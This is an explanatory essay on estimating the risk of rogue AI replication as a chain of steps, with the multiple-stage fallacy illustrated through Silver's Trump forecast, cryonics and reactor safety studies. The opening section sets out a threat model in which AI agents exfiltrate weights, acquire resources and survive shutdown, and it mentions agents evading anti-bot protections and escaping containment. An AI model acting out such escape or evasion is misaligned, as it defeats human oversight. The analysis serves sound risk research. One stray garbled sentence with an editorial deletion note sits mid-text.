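# Estimating the risk of rogue AI replication as a chain of steps, and the multiple-stage fallacy objection

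## Rogue replication as a chain of steps, and the arithmetic of multiplying

Rogue replication is when AI agents run and copy themselves on computers that no human controller can switch off. An AI agent here is a language model that can use tools to run commands, browse websites and work through a long task without a person approving each action. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. A copy on a second machine works as well as the original and keeps running if the original is switched off.

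In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook survey, Grey and Segerie (2025) say that to replicate on its own, an agent would have to earn money, get computing resources, install and maintain copies of itself, and adapt when circumstances or security measures changed. They treat replication as a possible route to permanent loss of control, partly because the usual remedies, such as shutting down a company's servers, stop working once copies run somewhere else. They also predict a kind of natural selection, which nobody has observed, in which copies that earn more or evade detection better would crowd out the rest.

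Newspapers in 2026 use the word "rogue" for behaviour that falls far short of rogue replication. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* describes a fleet of agents on a Tencent cloud platform that tried to get round a map service's anti-bot protections while working out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the researchers who reported on them, roughly defines rogue behaviour as an agent acting outside the bounds of its task. Many agents have been rogue by that definition, but the zoo agents came from an evaluation, and nothing in the account suggests that they copied themselves anywhere. Sourbut (2026) makes a more useful distinction in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. He writes that AIs have already broken into other people's computers and out of containment, but that full escape remains hypothetical, though perhaps nearby. Rogue replication would come only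 after full escape.

### Five steps and no record to count

An escaped agent is still some way from a disaster. For rogue replication to end in catastrophe, five things have to happen:

1. Capability: someone builds an agent that can get computing power, install working copies of itself and cope with obstacles unaided. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave this set of abilities the name autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) in 2023.
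2. Getting outside control: such an agent comes to run on machines that its developer cannot switch off. It might copy its own weights out of the developer's systems (exfiltration), a thief might do it, or a person might deliberately set loose a model whose weights are public.
3. Acquiring resources: the agent gets enough money or hardware to keep running and to multiply. Grey and Segerie name identity checks as one of the obstacles that still stopped the models of 2025.
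4. Surviving attempts at removal: cloud companies close accounts, police and security researchers hunt for copies, and enough copies persist anyway.
5. Causing catastrophe: the surviving population does enormous damage, or helps somebody else to do it.

None of these steps is defined precisely enough yet to be given a probability. Grey and Segerie reserve "catastrophic" for risks that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population. A forecaster who counts a few billion dollars of damage as catastrophic should give the last step a much higher probability than one who uses their definition, even if the two agree about what is likely to happen. The period matters too, because the probability of AI having the required capability by the end of next year is very different from the probability by 2050.

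An insurer can estimate the chance that a car gets stolen without breaking theft into steps, by dividing the number of thefts by the number of cars. For rogue AI replication, the count so far is zero. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, who studies botnets (networks of hijacked computers) at Georgia Tech, puts self-replicating models "in the future", though he expects to see them. A count of zero over a few years is consistent with a very wide range of risks, especially when the technology has changed greatly in that time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess.

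Each step is easier to assess than the whole chain. Laboratory tests provide evidence about capability, past intrusions about escaping control, and the history of botnets about survival. People with different expertise can each be asked about the step they know. Listing the steps also shows where a defence might stop the process. It is therefore natural to give each step a probability and multiply them.

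### What "given" means

The rule for doing so, for three events, is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and it extends to five events, or fifty, in the same way. The rule is exact. It holds whether or not the events influence one another, so there is nothing wrong with multiplying as such. The difficulty lies in which numbers go in.

P(B) is an unconditional probability, the chance of B whether or not A happens. P(B given A) is a conditional probability, the chance of B when A has happened. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* explains the difference with a pack of cards. The first card drawn has a 4 in 52, or 1 in 13, chance of being an ace. If the player puts that ace back and shuffles, the second card has the same chance, so the chance of two aces in a row is 1 in 169. If the ace stays out, three aces remain among 51 cards, so the second card has a 1 in 17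 chance of being an ace, and the chance of two in a row is 1 in 221.

If the first card stays out and we haven't seen it, the second card's chance of being an ace is still 1 in 13. Multiplying by this unconditional probability is an easy mistake. To find the chance that both cards are aces, we multiply the first card's chance by the conditional probability, which is the chance that the second card is an ace given that the first one was. The conditional and unconditional probabilities are equal only when the events are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of the other.

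The question about survival in rogue replication is long because it has to include the earlier steps. Given that capable agents exist, that some have escaped control, and that those have acquired money and machines, how likely is it that enough of them survive attempts to remove them? A forecaster who hears only "could AI agents survive a serious attempt to remove them?" will probably picture today's agents against today's defenders, and so answer a different question.

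The forecaster also chooses how many steps to use, and that choice can distort the estimate. UA.News' *Autonomous AI Could Spread Over the Internet* (2026) reports that Anthropic's study of October 2026 divides the spreading alone into finding targets, gaining access, configuring the model to run and propagating further. Suppose a forecaster gives one step a 50% probability and then splits it into three smaller steps. Splitting the step doesn't change the risk, so the three conditional probabilities must still multiply to 50%, which means about 79% each if they are equal. If the forecaster instead gives each smaller step 50%, the product is 12.5%, three-quarters lower than the original estimate.

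### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

Even if nobody knows how the steps depend on one another, their unconditional probabilities limit the probability that all of them happen. It can be no higher than the probability of the least likely step, since that step has to happen too. It can be no lower than the sum of the probabilities minus (n − 1), where n is the number of steps, or than zero if that difference is negative.

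The lower limit is easier to see by counting failures. Suppose there are five steps, each with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure. The joint probability is lowest when no two steps fail in the same case. Some step then fails in 50% of cases, and all five succeed in the other 50%. The formula gives the same result, 4.5 − 4 = 0.5. The joint probability therefore lies between 50% and 90%, and it would be 59% if the steps were independent.

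When the steps are less likely, the limits constrain the joint probability very little. For five steps at 30% each, the lower limit works out to 1.5 − 4, which is negative, so the joint probability can be anything from zero to 30%. Independence gives 0.24%, near the bottom of that range. So when each step is fairly unlikely, assuming independence gives close to the lowest possible estimate, and dependence could raise that estimate far more than it could lower it.

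Dependence between steps can also make the true chance lower than the product. Suppose half of all agents are reckless, with a 90% chance of breaking out and a 10% chance of surviving removal, while the other half are cautious, with a 10% chance of breaking out and a 90% chance of surviving removal. Across all agents, each step has a 50% chance, so multiplying gives 25%. The true chance of both is 9%, because most of the agents that break out are reckless ones, which defenders find easily.

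### Five steps at 30%

Suppose a forecaster judges each of the five steps of rogue replication separately and gives each a 30% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all five is 0.3⁵, or 0.24% (about 1 in 400), which is low enough that many people would stop worrying.

But suppose that the forecaster's 30% comes from being unsure what sort of world this is. There is a 25% chance of a permissive world, where computer security is weak everywhere and defenders are slow, and where each step succeeds 90% of the time. There is a 75% chance of a resistant world, where each succeeds 10% of the time. The chance of any single step is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1, which is 30%, exactly as before. The chance of all five is

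0.25 × 0.9⁵ + 0.75 × 0.1⁵ = 14.8%

or about 61 times the earlier figure. Within either world the steps are independent. They hang together only because they share a cause, and the forecaster does not know whether that cause is present.

| Step | Judged on its own | Given all earlier steps | All steps so far | All steps so far, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
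| Getting outside control | 30% | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| Acquiring resources | 30% | 87% | 18.3% | 2.7% |
| Surviving removal | 30% | 90% | 16.4% | 0.81% |
| Causing catastrophe | 30% | 90% | 14.8% | 0.24% |

The probabilities in the conditional column rise because each success is evidence that the forecaster is in the permissive world. Before the first step, the chance of being in that world is 25%. After the first success it is 75%, because the permissive world accounts for 22.5 of the 30 percentage points in that step's chance of success. After the second success it is 96%, so the forecaster is almost certainly in the world where steps succeed nine times in ten.

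Anyone who reads that rogue agents have a 90% chance of surviving removal, and then a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, will suspect the forecaster of overconfidence, especially if the same forecaster said 30% about both an hour ago. But each 90% assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, so the estimates are consistent, and in this example 90% is the correct value. A forecaster who keeps 30% for capability but won't go above 60% for any later step, in order to seem more reasonable, arrives at 3.9%, about a quarter of the right answer.

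I chose nothing subtle here would be the honest label for the example, which is deliberately stark.

*(Correction: please delete the one-sentence paragraph just above, a garbled draft line. The text continues here.)*

The example uses deliberately extreme success rates. If they were 60% and 20% instead of 90% and 10%, with the same 25% chance of the permissive world, each step would still have a 30% chance of success, but the joint probability would be 2.0%, about eight times the independent figure. The 25% is also a guess, and the 14.8% depends almost entirely on it. The arithmetic shows that five ratings of 30% are compatible with very different overall risks, but it can't establish how strongly the real steps share a cause.

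### One in 73 million

A British murder trial involved the same mistake, with only two events to multiply. In November 1999 a jury convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons, who had died about thirteen months apart. A paediatrician, Sir Roy Meadow, had testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was about 1 in 73 million. The figure came from a study that estimated the risk of one cot death at 1 in 8,543 for households with none of three risk factors (a smoker, no wage, a mother under 27 with an earlier child). Squaring 8,543 gives about 73 million.

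In *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, written for her appeal, Dawid explained that squaring 1 in 8,543 is right if and only if the second child's risk is still 1 in 8,543 after the first child has died. Brothers share genes and a home, so a first cot death makes it more likely that something in one or the other predisposes the family's babies to cot death, which raises the risk to the next. He also rejected assuming independence by default when information is lacking, calling it "a very extreme and a priori unreasonable position". The Royal Statistical Society (2001) rejected the squared figure even as an approximation, because the error was likely to be very large and in one particular direction.

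The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in *Clark, R v* (2003) mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results suggesting that one boy might have died of an infection. But the court thought the statistic would, in all probability, have been a separate ground for allowing the appeal. It also noted that, if the figure were right, a programme supporting parents after a cot death would have been guarding against a risk that hardly existed.

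Later work put some numbers on the dependence. In *Recurrence rates for sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS)*, Campbell, Hall and colleagues (2008) found that 18 second cot deaths followed a cohort of 6,373 first ones, whereas the general rate of 1 in 1,300 would have produced about five. Their explanation has the same structure as the two-world example, since families who have lost one baby are more likely to be high-risk families, for whom the rate can be as high as 1 in 214. They conclude that multiplying within a group of similar families is legitimate if every shared risk factor is known. Because some factors may be unknown, nobody can say how much the risk rises for a particular family. Similarly, a forecaster of rogue replication can safely multiply within each imagined world but can never be sure of having imagined the right ones.

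### More than one way through a step

Multiplication handles steps that must all happen. Often, though, a step can happen in several ways, any one of which is enough. If the routes are independent and have probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × (1 − q₃) …

because the step fails only if every route fails. Take getting outside control, with three routes: an agent copies out its own weights, a thief takes them and runs the agent, or somebody deliberately releases one. Give each route 30%. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. A forecaster who thought only of the agent copying itself out would have written 30% and carried less than half of the proper figure into the rest of the chain.

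A shared cause makes a chain of required steps more likely to succeed than it would be if the steps were independent, but it makes success by at least one of several alternative routes less likely. If each of the three routes has a 90% chance of success in the permissive world and a 10% chance in the resistant one, the chance that at least one succeeds drops from 66% to 45%. This happens because the routes now tend to fail together, and to succeed together when one success would have been enough.

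Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who named the "multiple-stage fallacy", and other critics of chain estimates argue that multiplying makes almost anything look improbable, because people rate connected steps as if they were independent and leave out alternative routes. Those who criticize the warnings about rogue replication think estimates of the risk are too high, because vivid scenarios, long lists of routes and easy tests hide the steps that are still missing.

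## Nate Silver's six stages for Trump and the naming of the fallacy

The multiple-stage fallacy got its name in a dispute over an election forecast. In August 2015 Nate Silver, editor of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", in which he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. The Arbital wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the stages as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver thought Trump had at best a 50% chance of getting through each stage, and multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.56%.

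Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics* calls the choice of six stages arbitrary. The number matters a lot, because four stages at 50% each would have given Trump a 6.25% chance and seven would have given him 0.8%. *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* adds that Trump's rivals faced obstacles too. If each of the about sixteen candidates had faced six stages at even odds, their chances would have added up to 25%, although one of them was almost certain to win. This check can't be used for rogue replication, because there is no field of rivals whose chances must add up to 100%.

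In December 2015 Silver added a note to the post warning that the hardest hurdles were still ahead, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: 'We basically got the Republican race wrong'*. Yet by early January he was giving Trump a 12 or 13% chance, as Morris (2016) reports in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*. Iowa and New Hampshire hadn't voted, so at least four stages remained, and four stages at 50% each come to 6.25%, about half his estimate.

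By mid-March Trump had passed four stages. The remaining two, at 50% each, implied a 25% chance of the nomination. Traders on prediction markets thought his chances were much higher. They buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 74 cents implies a 74% chance. Rothschild (2016), in *The prediction markets were right about Tuesday's primaries*, combined prices from several markets and put Trump at 74% at the start of 15 March and 80% after that day's primaries. Volunteers in a forecasting tournament gave him 70%, according to Good Authority's *Forecasters predict Trump in Fla., Kasich in Ohio and the Democrats* (2016).

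| Date | Stages left | Implied by 50% per stage | Estimate at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | 6 | 1.6% | 2% (Silver) |
| Early January 2016 | at least 4 | 6.25% at most | 12 or 13% (Silver) |
| 15 March 2016 | 2 | 25% | 74%, rising to 80% (markets) |
| 1 April 2016 | 2 | 25% | 56% (Betfair) |

Arbital dates the comparison to late March and gives the market figure as 75%, which is a little high for that week. Trump was at about 70% on Betfair, a betting exchange, after he won Arizona, and had fallen to 56% by 1 April, according to Political Wire's *Trump Has to Win on First Ballot* (2016). HuffPost reports a steep drop around his defeat in Wisconsin a few days later. Even 56% is more than double the probability implied by Silver's six stages.

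### Silver's explanation of his mistake

Silver wrote two post-mortems in May 2016. In the first, he blamed the weakness of the Republican Party as an institution, the enormous media coverage of Trump, and the tribal loyalties of Republican primary voters. Each would have helped Trump at several stages. They are shared causes, like the permissive world in the earlier two-world example, though Silver did not describe them that way.

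He was harder on himself in the second. "We didn't just get unlucky," he wrote, as quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump*. He thought his big mistake was not having a statistical model. He had turned what he called "subjective odds" into percentages, which made them look more precise than they were. A proper model would have had little data, since the modern nomination process dates only from 1972. Silver also admitted that he had over-learned a lesson from the previous contest, when he scolded experts for being too sure that Herman Cain, another outsider, would lose. Cain dropped out a month later.

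Silver conceded that his early forecasts had been overconfident, but he argued that a probabilistic forecast is hard to judge from one event, and he warned against overcorrecting. None of the five lessons Business Insider lists is about multiplying the probabilities of stages.

Silver suggested that 10 to 12% would have been a better starting estimate of Trump's chances. According to a commenter on the blog of Sam Wang, who runs a rival election forecast, Silver had found six to eight earlier candidates comparable to Trump, all of whom had lost. If we start by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, the next such candidate has a 1 in 8 chance after six losses in six attempts, and a 1 in 10 chance after eight losses in eight. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, thought the new number was high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough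 to stay credible, and doubted that Silver would have revised anything if Trump had lost.

Wang attributes the forecast's failure to Silver overriding polls that had pointed to Trump for a long time. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* likewise describes the six stages as a wrong path that FiveThirtyEight had committed to. If that is right, at least some of Silver's 50% ratings were too low when he made them, and even fully accounting for dependence between the stages would not have corrected the forecast.

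### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky published his criticism on Facebook in March 2016, when Trump was the favourite but had not yet won. He had earlier called the mistake the "conjunction fallacy fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, and he had noticed people citing it to make almost any event seem improbable. He accepted that a low initial probability for Trump might have been reasonable, but he objected to Silver's use of stages.

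Yudkowsky's first complaint is that forecasters multiply unconditional probabilities when they should multiply conditional ones. To assign a probability to the "Delegate accumulation" stage, Silver had to picture a Trump who had already survived scrutiny, the early primaries and the winnowing of the field. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver instead pictured Trump as he was in August 2015.

Knowing that each stage's probability must be conditional on the earlier stages doesn't solve the problem, because people update too little on a surprise they only imagine. Silver certainly understood conditional probability. But supposing in August that Trump has won four stages "for some reason" leaves most of a forecaster's beliefs about politics in place, while watching him win them would change more of those beliefs. Yudkowsky cites no experiment showing this tendency and wonders whether it might be a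 sort of reverse hindsight bias. The rest of his case depends heavily on it, since without it, asking for conditional probabilities would be enough to fix the problem.

Forecasters also leave out alternative routes, so a stage on the list may not be necessary. Yudkowsky did not think this had mattered much in Silver's forecast. Arbital gives it more weight, because Trump collected enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight in the sixth. Market prices suggest that he could also have won without a first-ballot majority. After the 15 March primaries, Rothschild's 80% consisted of a 64% chance that Trump would win on the convention's first ballot and a 16% chance that he would win on a later one. Anyone who treated a first-ballot majority as a required step would have missed that 16%. Silver thought traders overrated the second route, writing in April that "If Trump doesn't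 win on the first ballot, he's probably screwed."

Forecasters also tend to give middling probabilities. Yudkowsky pointed out that a 74% chance of passing both remaining stages requires something like 90% for one and 80% for the other. Without a market supporting them, such numbers would have sounded overconfident, especially to people who have read that events rated at 90% usually happen less often than that. But too much caution about each step can make a forecaster far too confident that the final outcome won't happen. One reader of a later LessWrong post gives the example of a forecaster who divides a question into ten steps and feels uncomfortable going above 80% on any of them. The product can't exceed 11%, but if the right figure for each step was 95%, the right answer was 60%.

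His last point is that a sceptic who wants a small answer will be tempted to list more stages, because each additional stage with a middling probability shrinks the product.

Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason this way. He said he never had, and Arbital quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology", given that even Silver couldn't make it work. But his own reading of the market is also a chain estimate, 90% times 80%, which comes to 72%, close to the actual price. Multiplying worked there because he already knew the price and could choose step probabilities to fit. His objection is therefore really that people can't be trusted to find those probabilities without knowing the answer in advance.

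### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, which he called an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him, meaning that an organisation would freeze him at death and people in the future would revive him. He listed the things that could go wrong (a commenter counted about thirty), gave each a probability and multiplied the chances of avoiding them.

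Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote to the original had explained. For example, the collapse of society and the bankruptcy of his cryonics organisation are closely connected, so his figure for bankruptcy covered only the cases in which society survived. He had also tried to imagine what the world would be like at the later steps. He thought a simulation of his brain was fairly unlikely to be too expensive to run, since a civilisation able to scan a frozen brain would probably have very cheap computers.

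The only alternative route he thought mattered was for doctors to revive the frozen body itself, instead of scanning the brain and running it on a computer. This was possible in theory, but he gave it less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect tissue from ice damage are so toxic. He rated the stranger possibilities other people had suggested, such as copies of him in other universes, even lower.

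Kaufman admitted that middling probabilities had been a problem in his first version, where the many "other" categories together gave a 75% chance of failure for unspecified reasons. He had since published a corrected version, but Yudkowsky still regarded it as a trick. Kaufman denied being a motivated sceptic. He said two friends had mostly convinced him that cryonics was worthwhile, and he had decided how high the probability must be for him to sign up before he built the model.

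Kaufman agreed with Yudkowsky about updating too little, though. He called it a real downside of the method and a reason to take its predictions less seriously. A commenter on a repost of Yudkowsky's text showed how it could affect the cryonics estimate. By Kaufman's numbers, there was only about a 3% chance that everything through long-term storage would go well. If it did, there would probably be a reason, perhaps that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. In that world people would also be working harder on revival, so nearly all the later risks would be smaller. Kaufman would have needed to think of this and carry it through thirty probabilities, and the commenter doubted that he had.

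Kaufman also defended the method in general. He argued that thinking through the steps protects against the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect a project to go as smoothly as its plan. He pointed to conversion funnels, which businesses use to predict how many website visitors will buy something by estimating the share who get through each step and multiplying those shares. He wrote that the results aren't perfect but are much better than guessing the overall rate. Yudkowsky had offered two examples of failure, and Kaufman wanted to see many more before calling the method a fallacy.

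The funnel is a good answer to the claim that nobody should ever multiply stages, but it is less help to someone estimating a unique event. A shop can count how many of the people who filled a basket went on to pay, and that is a conditional frequency because people who left earlier aren't in the count. Kaufman had no such counts for cryonics, and there are none for most steps of rogue replication. A comment from someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, is more relevant. Relying on memory and citing no scores, the commenter said that the top forecasters there used the method "all the time" and that nobody seemed to think it inaccurate.

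### The chain rule is an identity

The argument came up again on the forum LessWrong in *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between two invented characters. Doomimir, the pessimist, says that two dozen things may change when AI systems become stronger than humans, and that people won't solve every resulting problem on the first try. Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy again, this time making safety look improbable.

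She supposes that a claim's correct probability is 90%, and that an opponent divides the claim into 24 sub-claims which must all be true. Rating each at 95% sounds generous, but if they are independent the product is 29%. To get back to 90%, each would need about 99.6%. She compares this to image generators, which exist even though a sceptic could once have listed hands, birds, composition and colour as separate things for a program to get right, and concluded that it would never get them all right. The sceptic would have been wrong because the problems weren't separate. Her example also shows how the reverse multiple-stage fallacy works, since the same ratings give a 71% chance that at least one sub-claim is false when the correct figure is 10%.

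One person who replied to the dialogue jokes about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule, the formula for multiplying conditional probabilities, is false. The rule is an identity, so any error must come from the inputs. The person names two faults, treating optional stages as required and failing to condition properly on earlier stages, and complains that people remember the fallacy's name but forget these faults.

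It also gives a case where proper conditioning lowers a probability. Suppose an AI developer has fixed problems A, B and C, but only after each one appeared. All three stages count as passed, but the record suggests that the developer will not prevent problem D in advance. A developer who had prevented the first three would deserve more confidence. In both cases, a forecaster has to ask how the earlier stages were passed, not just whether they were.

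This reply refutes Yudkowsky's blanket ban on logical grounds, but it doesn't refute his psychological claim, because an identity still gives wrong answers when people reliably put the wrong numbers into it. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that the answers are systematically too low even when the probabilities are meant to be conditional.

### What one nomination can show

Of fifty unrelated events that a good forecaster rates at 2%, about one should happen. Trump's nomination therefore doesn't refute Silver's 2% forecast, but it does count against it, because a forecaster who had said 10% gave the actual result five times as much probability. Yudkowsky also chose the example when he could already see how it was turning out. FiveThirtyEight had compared Trump with Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, who both lost, and the same six-stage analysis would have looked sound if applied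 to either of them.

The implied 25% is a better test because it isolates what Silver should have believed after the first four stages. If each 50% rating was conditional on Trump surviving the earlier stages, the ratings implied a 25% chance that he would survive the last two. If the ratings were unconditional, Silver should not have multiplied them.

Silver could defend the 25% as an average over the ways Trump might have passed four stages, from scraping through to winning easily. Traders in March knew which had happened. But if both the 25% and the market prices were well calibrated, a price of 74% or more could have turned up in at most about a third of the cases in which Trump got that far (0.25 ÷ 0.74), and that maximum assumes he had no chance in the others. The March price is therefore some evidence against Silver's estimates, but something that might happen one time in three is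 not strong evidence of a mistake, let alone of a mistake that everybody makes.

Trump's chance in the original forecast would still have been low if only the last two stages had been corrected. With 50% for each of the first four stages and 74% for the last two together, his chance in August 2015 comes to 4.6%, about three times Silver's 1.56%. A forecaster who kept the 74% but gave each of the first four stages about 38% would have arrived at Silver's figure.

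Showing a systematic bias would require many chain estimates of events whose outcomes are now known, chosen without looking at the outcomes. If events rated at 2% happened 6% of the time, the method's estimates would be too low. Detecting this would take many forecasts, because in a set of 50 the difference would be between about one event and three, which could easily be luck. In a set of 200, it would be between about four and twelve.

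Researchers would also need to compare staged estimates with direct ones, since people who guess the whole probability at once may do worse. They could randomly assign forecasters to estimate the same probabilities all at once, in three steps or in ten. If the estimates fell as the number of steps rose, that would confirm Yudkowsky's point about middling probabilities. Researchers could then use the outcomes to check which method was most accurate.

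Testing his claim about imagined surprises would take a different experiment. Forecasters would estimate the probability of each later step, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Researchers would wait to see which chains got that far, then compare the original estimates with what followed. This test needs fewer cases because the probabilities are far from zero. Among ten independent chains like Trump's, we would expect two or three successes at the implied 25%, and about seven at the markets' 74%.

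## Reactor accident estimates and experiments on judging lists

Nuclear engineers have been multiplying failure probabilities since the 1960s, and the world's reactors have now run long enough to give some idea of how often they melt down. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) reports that in 1966 General Electric argued that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance per year of a catastrophic failure, because three major subsystems would all have to fail and each failed only once in a hundred years. This estimate holds only if the three failures are independent.

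The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400, was a far more serious attempt. About sixty people under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, spent three years and about $4 million estimating the probability of a core melt, in which a reactor's uranium fuel overheats until it melts. Commercial reactors of the kind they studied had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a core melt, so the team could not estimate the probability by counting past melts.

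They used event trees and fault trees instead. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and follows what could happen next, such as whether emergency cooling works and whether the containment building holds. Each path through the tree is a chain, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities along it. A fault tree starts from a failed system, such as emergency cooling, and traces back to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could explain it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of the parts failing if all of them must fail, and uses the formula for alternative routes if any one failure is enough. The team could therefore estimate how often a system would fail even if the whole system had never failed, provided there were records for its parts.

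The team estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. For the hundred reactors expected in the United States by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The team allowed for an error of a factor of five either way, or a range from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. In the executive summary, the team also told the public that a reactor accident killing a thousand people was about as likely as a meteor doing so.

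The most severe accident in the study, with 3,300 early deaths, had a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission had used a poll of experts to put the probability of an accident with 3,400 deaths at around one in a million, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Nobody can say how much of this thousandfold drop came from breaking the accident into a long list of steps, which critics of chain estimates would expect to lower the result. The 1957 calculation also deliberately assumed the worst about the consequences, whereas Rasmussen's team worked out how often a large release, bad weather and a crowded site would coincide.

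### Failures with a common cause

In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) endorsed event trees and fault trees as a method. They couldn't tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study's uncertainty range, a factor of five, was too small. Lewis said in a television interview (*Nuclear Reactors*, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report) that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty. The Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary.

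One of the review's main complaints was about common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several components meant to back each other up. Its most striking example involves control rods, which shut a reactor down when they slide into the core. Rasmussen's team had to estimate the chance that three neighbouring rods in a boiling-water reactor would all fail. Each rod had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. All three would fail one time in a trillion if rods fail independently, but one time in a million if 1% of single failures come from something that stops every rod. The team took the geometric mean of these two results (the square root of their product) and got one in a billion.

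Lewis and colleagues wrote, "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." An ordinary average gives about one in two million, five hundred times higher. It is the right calculation for someone who thinks the two assumptions are equally likely. As in the earlier example of the permissive and resistant worlds, nearly all the risk lies in the world where things go wrong together, so giving that world a 50% chance only halves the risk.

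The error for the shutdown system as a whole was probably much smaller. The entire system had failed during a test at an American-designed reactor in Germany. From that one failure in 659 reactor-years, Lewis and colleagues calculated a failure probability four to five times the study's.

In March 1975, seven months before the final version of the study came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama showed how a common cause could disable safety systems that should have been independent. The builders had broken rules about keeping the systems' cables apart, so one fire knocked out several of them. Seven of the eleven pressure relief valves failed early, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. By then, the only pump supplying the reactor with water was meant for another purpose and was too small to cope for long. The crew repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor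 down safely.

The last four valves failed at the same time because they shared a supply of compressed air, which ran out. Rasmussen's team had modelled the timing as random and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, under the same model, a car that had just gone 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

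WASH-1400 hardly counted fire among the important causes of accidents, although the team had written that their systematic approach was unlikely to have missed anything that would change the overall risk much. Their way of selecting accidents for study made such omissions more likely, because they looked for common causes mainly within sequences that already seemed reasonably probable. A sequence that needs five separate failures looks improbable and drops out before that search, even if one earthquake could cause all five.

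In 2011 a tsunami disabled twelve of the 13 backup diesel generators at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Raju supposes that each generator has a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that exactly twelve fail in the same year is about 1 in 85 billion.

Some of the errors in WASH-1400 made reactors look more dangerous than they were. After human error started the Browns Ferry fire, people saved the reactor by improvising, and the study gave little credit for that kind of improvisation. Rasmussen's team had also made the cautious assumptions that regulators prefer. Because there were errors in both directions, Lewis and colleagues, after a year's work, would not say whether the estimate was too high or too low.

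### Comparing the estimate with the accident record

Six months after the review, in March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Sources count comparable accidents differently. According to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), the International Atomic Energy Agency does not publish a historical database of the accidents rated on its severity scale. Raju counts reactors at commercial plants where a significant amount of fuel melted. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* includes experimental reactors. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, recognises only three significant accidents.

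| Estimate or count | Accidents | Reactor-years | One accident per |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASH-1400's estimate | – | – | 20,000 reactor-years |
| Raju, to the end of 2012 | 8 | 15,247 | 1,906 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 2,541 |
| Visualizing Energy, to the end of 2021 | 10 | over 19,000 | about 1,900 |
| World Nuclear Association | 3 | over 20,000 | about 6,700 |

Raju prefers to count the three melted cores at Fukushima separately, because each reactor contributes its own operating time to the total. But his simplest statistical test treats accidents as independent, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so for that test it is better to count Fukushima once, for a total of six accidents. At WASH-1400's central estimate, 15,247 reactor-years should have produced 0.76 accidents, and the chance of six or more is about 1 in 7,000. At the top of the study's range,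 1 in 4,000, the chance is 19%. The worldwide record is therefore strong evidence against the central estimate but is compatible with the top of the range.

That comparison is unfair to Rasmussen's team, who studied American water-cooled reactors. Raju's list includes two French gas-cooled reactors and Chernobyl, which had a very different design. Roughly a hundred American reactors have run for about fifty years, or some 5,000 reactor-years, with one core melt at a commercial plant, Three Mile Island. At the team's estimated rate, the expected number of core melts over that period is 0.25, and the chance of at least one is 22%. Three Mile Island is therefore only weak evidence against the estimate.

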